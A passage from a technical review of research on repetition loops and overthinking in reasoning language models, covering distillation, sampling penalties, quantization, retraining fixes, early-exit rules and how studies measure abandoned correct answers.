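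Limits also distort comparisons of length and accuracy. Every unfinished trace has the maximum length and counts as wrong, so accuracy among the longest traces will look low even if length does no harm. Reporting right, wrong and unfinished answers separately, along with the limit, would avoid much of this confusion. Rerunning the test with a higher limit would also help separate slow traces, which may then finish, from loops, which will usually fill the extra space.

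## Experiments that change training or sampling to find what causes loops

Researchers can narrow down the cause of loops by changing one thing, such as a model's size, its training data or the way software picks each token, and checking whether the loops change.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis and colleagues first compared nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Each model wrote 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no penalty on repeated text. Their main rule counts a response as looping if it contains 20 copies of a 30-token sequence. The table shows the share of looping responses at temperature 0 under this rule, a stricter one and a looser one.

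| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times (main rule) | 30 tokens, 60 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B (student of QwQ-32B) | 30% | 27% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B (student of QwQ-32B) | 10% | 9% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% | 49% |

Nearly all the extra cases under the loosest rule were false alarms, such as a response that kept reusing one algebraic expression. But under every rule, the smaller models in a family loop more than the larger ones, and students loop more than their teacher. The effective sample is smaller than the number of responses, because at temperature 0 a model writes much the same response to a problem each time. The results therefore amount to the smallest OpenThinker student looping on about 18 of the 60 problems and its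 teacher on two or three.

The same student also looped more on hard problems, with loops in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, looping more on easy problems because their typical loop begins after they have found the answer.

Pipis and colleagues identify two specific errors in learning that produce loops. They attribute loops to "errors in learning" because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop exactly as often as the teacher. The two specific errors are more useful than this general explanation, which explains little by itself because any difference between student and teacher is an error in learning by definition.

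### A next step that is too hard to learn

The first error arises when the step that would advance the solution is hard to learn and a step that goes back over old ground is easy. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the training traces take the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. Proposition 3.1 of Pipis and colleagues describes a model that can't tell the situations apart. The best it can do in training is to match the overall frequencies:

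P(easy step) = p

P(each hard step) = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and five situations, the student gives the easy step a probability of 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.7 evenly among the five hard steps, giving each 0.14. Under greedy decoding, the teacher would make progress because its most likely step is the correct one, at 0.7. The student's most likely step is the easy one, so it restates the fact, returns to the same situation and restates it again. At this value of p, three indistinguishable situations are enough to cause the loop.

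With the same numbers, the student takes the easy step about 90% of the time at temperature 0.2, about 48% at 0.5, and 30% at 1. At temperature 1 it no longer gets stuck, but it still finds the correct step on only 14% of its tries. If it can return and try again after each failure, it needs about seven tries on average, while the teacher needs 1.4.

To test this in a real network, Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter model from scratch on walks through small graphs. Each graph has a start node connected to a central node, from which five paths lead outward, one of them to the goal. The model gets a list of the connections and has to write a walk from start to goal. In the training walks, each move goes one node closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back and following a path once on it are easy to learn, but choosing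 the right path at the center is hard.

Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the center. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking one of the five paths at random. When the researchers shortened the paths, which makes the right choice at the center easier to learn, the looping disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect.

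In another version, the training walks sometimes explored a wrong path before returning. A model trained on these walks almost never reached the goal at temperature 0 but reached it 72% of the time at temperature 1. Even at temperature 1, its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Real models show a similar pattern. The OpenThinker students rarely loop at high temperatures, but they still write longer traces than their teacher.

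Pipis and colleagues also varied the network's size while keeping the task the same. On graphs with short paths, a 12-layer model never went back from the center to the start under greedy decoding. A two-layer model did so about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer model about 53 times. This is better evidence about the effect of size than the AIME comparison, because these models differ only in size.

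### The same wrong turn at every return

The second error can occur without a hard step. In this experiment, each training walk takes one of the five paths at random, follows it to its end, and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05, but it tended to favor the same path each time it returned to the start.

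Greedy decoding turns this slight preference into a loop. The model visited its most-used path an average of about 12 times per walk and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At the higher temperatures tested, accuracy rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as long as the teacher's. Randomness is enough to fix the looping here because the errors are small.

The persistence is not very surprising, since the model faces much the same choice each time it visits the center. Self-conditioning seems a less likely explanation, because the second most likely path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and a model using greedy decoding never takes its second choice.

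A small change to the training data stopped the looping. When the training walks made each path already tried less likely by 0.1, the model never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Editing teachers' traces in the same way might teach a student to try something new when it returns to an earlier decision.

A third experiment examined the growing confidence that makes loops hard to leave. The researchers reused the hard-step task, but made one in every thousand training walks an endless loop between start and center. These loops were too rare to change the model's behavior early in a walk, but after several returns, the probability of going back again climbed towards 1. At temperature 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34. A few repetitive documents in a training set might have the same effect on a language model.

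It is less certain how far this applies to real reasoning. Pipis and colleagues cut two looping traces by a student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, at the point of trouble, then had the student and its teacher each write 50 continuations of each trace at temperature 0.7. On a problem about pairing letters, GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a key insight. On the divisibility problem, where the student kept running into the same contradiction, 19 of its continuations escaped, compared with all 50 of the teacher's. Both results are consistent with the student giving too little probability to the step that would make progress. But they come from only two traces, and nobody has listed a real model's possible next steps and their probabilities, as one can for a graph.

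### Why LoopBench showed no effect of size

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. This seems to contradict the findings above, but their results for individual models suggest that the conflict is smaller than it seems. At temperature 0.1, the setting closest to greedy decoding, two model families looped on LoopBench as follows:

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops | Total |
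|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61% | 31% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 21% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 30% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8% | 33% | 40% |

Larger models also loop less on LoopBench among the Qwen models distilled from R1, the family that both groups tested. In the Qwen3 family, total looping rises slightly with size, but only because of numerical loops. Unlike AIME, LoopBench includes very long decimal calculations. If size mainly helps a model find its next step, it should help little with a long division in which the next step is obvious and the digits repeat.

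The groups also tested different ranges of model sizes. LoopBench's smallest reasoning model has 7 billion parameters, while the sharpest drop on AIME came between 1.5 and 7 billion. The groups used different rules and sampling too. Duan and colleagues applied a mild repetition penalty, allowed only the five most likely tokens at temperature 0.1, and told models to write out every step. Pipis and colleagues used no penalty and kept each model's default limits on which tokens it could choose. Any of these choices could change how much models of different sizes loop, and no one has varied them one at a time.

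The disagreement over distillation is partly about what to compare. Pipis and colleagues compared students with their own teacher. Duan and colleagues looked at whether distilled models as a group loop more than other models. In one strong counterexample they report, a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later R1 looped on 23% of LoopBench problems at temperature 0.1, while the ordinary Qwen3-8B looped on 36%. The hard-step account is consistent with this result because it predicts loops where a student can't learn its teacher's steps, however the student was made.

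*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) provides separate evidence that model size affects looping, although it used one of the same contests as Pipis and colleagues. In failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, larger models less often kept resuming from a point they had already found to be wrong, which the paper counted as a loop.

### Penalties on repeated text

A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens the model has already used, which makes a loop easier to leave. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when the penalty is enough to let a model leave a loop. They repeated sentences and short structured passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models and measured the probability of another copy. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked through the last ten repetitions, meaning the software had discarded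 every token except the next one in the loop. With unrestricted sampling, none were locked.

A fixed penalty may not undo this. Suppose the next token in the loop has a probability of 0.99. Subtracting 2 from its score lowers the probability to about 0.93, which is still above 0.9, so the loop continues. Subtracting 3 lowers it to 0.83, which makes escape possible, but once repetition has pushed the probability above 0.9945, a penalty of 3 is no longer enough. Escape is guaranteed only if the penalty keeps growing faster than the model's confidence. This may help explain why models still looped so often on LoopBench, which used a repetition penalty that doesn't grow with the number of repeats.

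Stronger penalties can lower accuracy. DRY, a popular option in software for running models locally, penalizes a token more the longer the passage it would repeat, and it lowered accuracy on two standard mathematics sets by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. To protect formatting, DRY also ignores matches that extend past a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so it does little against loops made of short lines. In Chen and Wang's tests, all 199 loops that remained with DRY on had at most seven tokens between such marks.

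Their alternative counts how many times the same continuation has occurred and roughly triples the penalty with each further occurrence. When it replaced DRY's rule, only one of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the length limit and accuracy was preserved, though models produced fewer new items when writing lists. A calculation often has to restate a long expression once or twice, but seldom dozens of times, which probably explains why the alternative does less harm than DRY's rule.

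Chen and Wang supplied the repeated text themselves, so these experiments explain why a loop persists but not why it begins. A penalty can stop the model from repeating the same wording without improving its choice of next step.

### Less precise weights

Quantization saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 3 instead of 16. It adds small errors to the model without changing its training data, so it is another way to test whether errors in the probabilities lengthen traces.

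In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved 85.6% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems at full precision, with traces averaging 5,200 tokens. After the most damaging of several 3-bit conversions, it solved 47.0% and averaged 23,400 tokens. With another 3-bit method, it solved 71.6% and averaged 6,800 tokens. Larger models were generally less affected.

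The researchers then had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers by cause. At full precision, 19 of the 72 errors came from overthinking, in which the model reached the right answer but didn't settle on it. After the harshest conversion, 139 of the 265 errors did.

Lotfi and colleagues ran the two versions on identical text and compared their probabilities for each next token. The versions differed most where the original model was already uncertain, at tokens that included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". They barely differed on mathematical symbols. When the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of 50 words like "Wait", traces became 12% to 23% shorter on average and accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Penalizing 50 random tokens had no consistent effect, and penalizing the tokens on which the versions agreed most made traces up to 41% longer.

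This is stronger evidence than a count of "Wait" in looping traces, because the researchers changed how often the words appear and the traces changed as a result. But the words are only part of the cause. After the harshest conversion, the penalty cut overthinking errors by at most 58%, leaving about 58 errors, three times as many as at full precision. The study also measured length and abandoned answers, not loops.

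Compressing only the model's stored record of earlier tokens, and not its weights, did not change the rate of looping in one comparison. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jiguack reports in *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora* that Qwen3.5-9B looped in 48.4% of cases with or without this compression. jiguack had first blamed the compression but withdrew that explanation after running the comparison.

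### Retraining the token that starts a loop

Some of the largest reductions in looping have come from changing very little of a model's training. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, describes a method called Antidoom:

- The model answers prompts chosen to provoke loops, at low temperature.
- A program looks for passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters.
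- It finds the first token of the first repeat and collects up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions.
- Training makes the alternatives more likely than the original token at that one position, and holds the model's other probabilities close to their old values.

The loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1.0%, and that of an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. Test scores rose for both models. Liquid AI attributes the gains entirely to less looping, since the training contains no new mathematics or programming. That is plausible, but the training could also have changed answers that would never have looped.

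Before the training, the LFM model scored better as temperature rose and loops became rarer. Afterwards, it scored best near temperature 0 and worse at 1. For these models, randomness seems to have helped mainly by preventing loops rather than by aiding exploration. In the graph experiments, exploration helped because the model hadn't learned which path to take.

Antidoom's data also suggest that words of doubt start only a minority of loops. In the LFM model, the most common first token of a repeat was "the", at 11.4%. "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together accounted for about 13%. Such words could still lead a model into difficulty earlier in the trace.

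Stopping a loop at its first token doesn't remove its cause. Liquid AI found that one round of training could expose new loops that began with other tokens, and that training for too long often created more loops. When Lazaridis's group applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B, most outputs that had looped before still ran to the token limit.

Some other loops can have a very localized cause within the model. In *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 models that collapsed into repetition up to 95% of the time when asked for long factual lists. Rewording the prompt, switching software and most changes to sampling didn't help, but editing one neuron did. They doubt that this edit would stop loops in reasoning.

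Liquid AI had used a blunter method on a smaller model. *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that supervised training on reasoning traces didn't stop loops. The company then had the model write six answers to each prompt and, if any of them looped, trained it to prefer the best answer to a looping one. Training a model to copy good traces never exposes it to its own loops, which is the problem of exposure bias again.

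### Unfinished answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, including those that loop, and an attempt that never reaches an answer earns no reward. But a small amount of it left the looping rate in the Phi-4 family about the same, at 43% before and 45% after. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports a benefit, although it measured the share of answers that hit a 32,000-token limit rather than loops. Reinforcement learning on its tasks lowered that share from 22.6% to 6.5% on a separate set of reasoning problems and cut the average answer from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Training on mathematics or code also lowered the share, so the subject of the training can't be the whole explanation.

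Much depends on how the training treats an attempt that runs out of room. If it simply counts as wrong, training makes every token in it less likely, including correct steps that happened to come before the limit. With 34 co-authors, Yu (2025), in *DAPO*, released a training system that offers two other treatments, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Overlong filtering leaves unfinished attempts out of the calculation. Soft overlong punishment reduces the reward gradually as an attempt nears the limit:

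new reward = reward − λ × max(0, (length − safe length) / (limit − safe length))

With a safe length of 12,000 tokens, a limit of 16,000 and λ = 1, an attempt of 14,000 tokens loses 0.5.

Filtering protects good partial work, but it also means the model isn't penalized for looping. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both treatments on a number puzzle with a small model. Filtering led to the longest answers, and neither treatment improved results. In a related experiment in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing a penalty on wrong attempts increased the average answer from 1,348 tokens to 1,861 and led to many more very long answers. Models in these settings evidently don't learn to stop unless training gives them an incentive to.

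A strict length limit in training can make answers too short. *DLER* (2025) found that when answers over the limit get no reward, all 16 attempts at many hard problems score zero, so the model learns mostly from easy ones. Its answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. Training on problems where some attempts succeeded and others failed let the model use more of the available length.

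None of these length rules distinguishes a loop from a long but necessary argument. *Know When to Stop* tries to do so by scoring each segment of a trace and comparing attempts at the same problem, so that a solution is not penalized for length the problem requires.

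## Measurements of correct answers reached and then abandoned

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to add 2 and 3. The model reached the answer after 39 tokens, then wrote 862 more. It gave the answer 13 times in all, checking it by subtraction, by counting objects and by converting the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. The researchers called this overthinking, a term that now covers any reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping.

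They split the responses of this model and R1 to three sets of school mathematics problems into "solutions", passages that each state an answer. When a response contained a right answer anywhere, the first solution was right more than 92% of the time. The models also wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones.

To measure efficiency, the researchers divided the number of tokens up to the first right answer by the total. For 2 + 3 this gives 39/901, or 4.3%. But a response that finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one gets the same score as one that keeps it.

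*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of overthinking that can occur after a model reaches the right answer. In verbose overthinking, the extra reasoning only wastes tokens, and the final answer is still right. In harmful overthinking, the model ends with a wrong answer.

### Forcing an answer partway through

Chen's group counted only answers that the model wrote out. Most later studies interrupt the model instead:

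- The model writes a full trace, and software splits it into steps, usually at line breaks.
- The software cuts the trace after each step in turn and adds a phrase that calls for an answer at once.
- The model completes the phrase, and a program checks the answer.

Caldarella and colleagues interrupted the reasoning trace with the phrase "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the start of an answer box. *CALM* (2026) describes doing this on a separate branch, so that the interruption doesn't become part of the trace.

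Suppose the right answer is 15, and the model answers 12 with no reasoning, then 15, 15, 9, 15 and 12 after steps one through five. Its minimum budget, the least reasoning it needs to answer correctly, is one step. The sequence contains two negative flips, from 15 to 9 and from 15 to 12. The sequence counts as harmful overthinking because it ends at 12.

A forced answer is the model's reply when interrupted, which may differ from anything it has concluded. A model wavering between two candidates can therefore seem to reach the right one and abandon it without ever settling on it. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, avoids this problem by reading only the diagnosis that the saved text already states. Forced answers can also be right by chance. Ten independent random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 94% of the time, although real forced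 answers are far from independent.

Forcing an answer early can also produce the opposite error, because a model halfway through a sound calculation may have to guess and get it wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) instead tracks how the likelihood of ending with the right answer changes from step to step. This shows where the reasoning is heading, which a forced answer may not.

Caldarella and colleagues checked their method on one model by changing the random seed, the wording of the phrase and the program that reads the answers. The ranking of questions by minimum budget stayed much the same, though changing the wording affected it more than changing the seed. Pure chance is unlikely to produce such stable rankings, but the model could still be guessing in a consistent way.

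### How much reasoning follows the answer

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026, *Stop When Reasoning Converges*) forced five open models to answer at points along their reasoning traces on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the first forced answer that matched the model's final one.

This figure is better read as an upper limit on the share of reasoning that models waste, though it is often taken as the share itself. It counts wrong final answers as well as right ones, and a model that has arrived at a wrong answer needs more reasoning, even if that reasoning doesn't help in the end. The first match may also be an early guess that the model drops and later returns to, in which case the reasoning in between may have been necessary.

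### How often models lose a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues measured harmful overthinking directly. Five models that reason about images ended with a wrong answer on about 10% of questions after giving the right one at an earlier cut. The rates were higher for two text-only models:

| Model and test | Right with no reasoning | Right at some cut | Right at the end | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
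| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 91.7% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 84.7% | 64.4% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 72.2% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

The same figures show how much reasoning helps. On GPQA, Qwen3 was right on 37.0% of questions before it began reasoning and on another 40.9% at some later cut. It lost the right answer on 22.1%. In each row, the models found about two right answers for every one they lost.

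The researchers emphasize that stopping at the first cut with the right answer would raise Qwen3's score on AIME from 58.3% to 91.7%. That gain comes from adding back the correct answers Qwen3 reached and then abandoned, and no real system could achieve it this way, because recognizing the first right answer requires knowing the answer. Lucky guesses also inflate the figures, especially on GPQA, where Qwen3's traces averaged about 125 steps and gave it many chances to name the right option in passing. Luck matters less on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999. But Qwen3's AIME percentages are all multiples of 1/12 and InternS1's are all multiples of 1/18, so they may come from very few questions.

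Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck does not explain the losses, based on the format of the questions. In the image benchmarks, the rate of harmful overthinking was 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on free-form questions. If lucky guesses explained the losses, the rate should be higher on multiple-choice questions. The argument is reasonable, but the two formats contain different questions, and if the free-form ones are harder, models would change their answers more often on them anyway.

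The researchers also followed traces step by step after the first right answer. The chance that the answer was still right fell quickly and levelled off at about 0.2 after roughly 100 further steps. In the two-state model of slips and repairs described earlier, this would mean that at each step a right answer is four times as likely to turn wrong as a wrong answer is to turn right. But the average trace in these tests had only about 17 steps, so traces that run for another 100 are very unusual, and the low figure probably comes from questions on which the model was badly stuck.

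Another language model compared the last correct cut with the finished trace in 4,842 cases of harmful overthinking to identify what went wrong. Calculation errors were never the largest category for any model on any benchmark. Most losses came from misreading the image or from faulty logic. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, although it explained that herring would increase.

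The survey by Hu and colleagues reports that overthinking often begins when a model's first, intuitive answer conflicts with its later step-by-step reasoning, so this conflict may be a trigger.

### Flips between token budgets

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, varied how long a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 could reason about the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The budgets ranged from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. The software enforced each budget by adding "Wait" to prolong a trace or inserting the end-of-thinking token to end it. The table shows accuracy and the reported number of flips at selected budgets.

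| Budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 118 | 38 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 87 | 52 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 43 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 11 | 83 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that beyond about 7,000 tokens, further reasoning spoils more answers than it corrects, but their flip counts can't be right as described. Each row is supposed to cover every flip from that budget up to 16,000 tokens, so both columns should shrink as the budget grows, and the last row should be empty. The rows can't each cover a single budget increase either, because 83 right answers could not have turned wrong in a test of 60 problems. Accuracy also kept rising until 12,000 tokens and then fell by less than one percentage point, which rules out losses on this scale.

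One reported accuracy score is also 55.8%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 60 problems can give, even though the researchers used a temperature of 0 and each problem should therefore have one answer per budget. This makes the study poor evidence about how often flips occur.

It is also unclear whether the flips occur within a single trace, because Zhou and colleagues compared answers from separate runs with different budgets. With greedy decoding, the longer run should in principle reproduce the shorter one and then continue, so a flip between budgets would be a flip within one trace. In practice, tiny numerical differences can make two greedy runs diverge, and the researchers don't report checking that the texts match.

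In 54 of the 80 negative flips they read (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method but made a mistake carrying it out. In the other 10, the text became repetitive or unfocused, and the answer changed for no clear reason.

The researchers' example of explicit rejection is a counting problem. With 4,000 tokens, the model uses a standard argument to get 220, which the researchers give as the right answer. With 8,000 tokens, it checks the count by another approach, raises the possibility that it has counted some cases twice, reconsiders the boundary cases and lowers its answer to 198. Double counting is a common mistake and was worth checking for, but the model changed its answer without finding a case it had counted twice. The researchers give a 2024 AIME problem number, but 220 doesn't appear to match the published answer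 to either problem with that number, so the example is best treated as an illustration.

Adding "Wait" might push a model to doubt a right answer, so Zhou and colleagues also examined 312 traces that passed 8,000 tokens without any prompting. They found a similar decline in accuracy. Either the length of those traces or the difficulty of the problems could explain it.

### Overwritten answers in hidden states

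Some models, called looped models, reason without writing by repeatedly applying the same layers to their internal state. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) studied a looped model with 7 million parameters that solves Sudoku puzzles. They could read its current solution after every update without prompting it for one. Accuracy peaked at 62.2% and fell to 58.1% as the model continued. Thirty-six updates after the model first solved a puzzle, 19.7% of its solutions were no longer correct. They call this latent overthinking, a term already used in *Think-at-Hard* (2025), and attribute it to noisy updates that overwrite correct deductions. When they let the model learn how much of each update to accept, it kept all its correct solutions over the same span. Larger looped models show related losses. *Monitoring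 latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports lower accuracy when models trained with four iterations run for six, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that extra iterations help up to a point and then hurt. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), giving every GPQA question extra iterations lowered accuracy at every depth tested. These results suggest that a model can lose a right answer even if it has no habit of writing "wait", although the small Sudoku solver is very different from a reasoning model.

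### When models backtrack

Reconsidering an earlier step can also rescue a trace. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) looked for differences between helpful and unhelpful backtracking in 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with reasoning switched off, scored each line for how strongly it retracted or redid earlier work. They grouped backtracks no more than 500 words apart into clusters and called a cluster of two or more a burst.

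Almost all traces, correct or wrong, contained at least one moderate backtrack. On the 2024 problems, the first one typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. The difference was much larger late in the trace, where moderate or stronger backtracks made up 4% to 5% of lines in the last twentieth of correct traces and 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also averaged 4.8 bursts, compared with 1.9 in correct traces.

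The difference in how early the first backtrack came is weaker evidence than it looks, because correct traces were much shorter, with a median of about 5,800 words compared with 14,900. The first backtrack came about a third of the way through a correct trace of typical length and a fifth of the way through a wrong one. So early backtracking is compatible with success, but these figures don't show that it helps. Length also accounts for most of the difference in bursts, since both groups had roughly one burst per 3,000 words.

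That explanation can't account for the late backtracking, because the comparison is between equal fractions of each trace. The same general pattern, with more bursts in wrong traces, appeared in 11 other combinations of model and benchmark. But a model that has found a convincing answer tends to spend its last lines writing it up, while one that hasn't is still searching. Late bursts may therefore be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. The study didn't record whether the wrong traces had ever contained the right answer, so it can't show how many of these bursts led a model to abandon a correct answer.

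### Leaving an idea too soon

A model can also abandon a promising approach before it produces any answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. In one trace, QwQ-32B-Preview started with a workable approach to a geometry problem, left it after 411 tokens, and wrote about 7,270 more while trying 24 other ideas before guessing an answer.

Wang and colleagues found that wrong responses from the reasoning models they studied were on average 225% longer than right ones and had 418% more changes of approach. Hard problems would produce this pattern too, because switching approaches makes sense when a model can't solve a problem. To find out whether the models had abandoned good ideas, the researchers had two other models judge whether each idea could lead to the right answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one idea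 that a judge accepted.

The judges' mistakes could account for much of this figure. In a check on 90 examples, they accepted about 18% of the bad ideas. If such mistakes were independent, the judges would have a 70% chance of accepting at least one bad idea in a response that contained six. The judges also knew the right answer, which may have made some ideas look more promising than they were.

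Wang and colleagues then discouraged the models from switching ideas by subtracting 3 from the scores of words such as "alternatively" for the first 600 tokens of each idea. This raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. This gain is better evidence that switching can do harm than the counts of switches are. R1's use of switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, so most of the removed switches had probably done little harm. Telling R1 to complete every idea didn't help.

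Reducing overthinking can worsen underthinking if a model is stopped before it has worked an idea through. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) therefore tests for both, using one set of questions that need little reasoning and another set that need more. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either one is low. GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace, scored 95.3% on the first set and 9.8% on the second, for an overall score of 17.8.

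### What early exit gains and loses

Early-exit rules try to stop a model once it has the answer. Some stop when the model assigns a high probability to a forced answer, and others stop when several forced answers in a row agree. Min and colleagues applied both rules to finished traces and checked the answer at the first point where each rule would have stopped the model. The answer was wrong at 44% of the stops based on confidence and 64% of those based on agreement.

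With further reasoning, the model corrected 42% of the wrong answers at which the confidence rule stopped and 55% of those at which the agreement rule stopped. Per 100 stops, the confidence rule would have prevented about 19 corrections and the agreement rule about 35. Agreement is the weaker signal because a model can repeat the same wrong guess several times while it is still working on the problem.

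These figures cover only one effect of stopping early. It also preserves correct answers that the model would later have abandoned, and accuracy in actual use includes both effects. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five benchmarks, with the percentage of tokens saved in brackets. A negative saving means that the forced answers used more tokens than stopping early saved.

| Rule | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
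|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| DEER (confidence) | 57.9% (21.5) | 61.2% (−30.7) | 81.3% (22.4) |
| Answer Convergence (agreement) | 35.1% (81.9) | 21.9% (83.7) | 23.2% (90.9) |
| PUMA | 60.2% (35.6) | 64.7% (20.1) | 82.5% (28.2) |

Stopping as soon as answers agreed greatly reduced accuracy, especially for the strongest model, which lost almost three-quarters of its correct answers. DEER lost far fewer than expected from the test on finished traces, perhaps because it stops less readily in use or because it sometimes stops before the model abandons a correct answer.

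Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, uses a small model to compare each step with the previous one and flag it if it adds nothing new. The software forces an answer only at flagged steps, and it normally stops the trace if two of them give the same answer with high confidence. A fallback can end long traces that keep repeating themselves. PUMA reduced token use by an average of 26.2% across the five models tested.

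PUMA's small gains in average accuracy depend on weighting all benchmarks equally, even though each AIME contest has only 30 problems and some benchmarks have hundreds. Most of the smallest model's gain comes from three more correct answers on AIME 2024. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, PUMA lowered the accuracy of all three models in the table by 0.2 to 2.7 points. It saves a useful amount of computation with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't recover many abandoned answers.

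Caldarella and colleagues also found that stopping early doesn't prevent losses. When they stopped their image models after five identical answers in a row, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. They report that harmful overthinking also rose, from 10.1% to 18.4% of questions, but this result is less reliable than the drop in accuracy because shortening the same traces can't produce it. Accuracy plus the rate of harmful overthinking equals the share of questions that a model ever gets right. Cutting steps from a trace can't raise that share, yet in the reported figures it rises from 76.6% to 82.7%.

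Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used backtracking to decide which traces to abandon, without forcing any answers. After 2,000 words, their rule discarded 22% of the traces for the 2024 problems and 27% for the 2025 problems. Accuracy among the remaining traces was 73.5% and 64.5%, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% for all traces, so discarding the same number at random would have worked about as well. The rule still did far better than keeping only traces that finished within 2,000 words. At 12,000 words, accuracy among the remaining traces rose to 79.4% and 69.3%, slightly below the 80.6% and 71.7% from a simple length limit. Most of the correct traces had already ended by then.

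## Statistical comparisons of whether length itself causes errors

In most studies so far, wrong traces were longer than right ones, but hard questions can produce that pattern even if length does no harm. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with several methods for shortening its reasoning. Wrong answers had longer traces on all three datasets, but traces also grew with problem difficulty.

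An invented example shows how misleading pooled data can be. A model attempts an easy question and a hard one 100 times each.

| | Right among short attempts | Right among long attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard question | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both together | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Length makes no difference to accuracy on either question, but pooled accuracy falls from 78% for short attempts to 42% for long ones because most of the long attempts are at the hard question.

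Comparing attempts at different questions is the weakest design because the questions can differ in difficulty. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question is better because the difficulty is the same, but whatever made one attempt longer may also have made it wrong. In the strongest design, researchers set the length themselves, for example with a token budget or by preventing the model from stopping.

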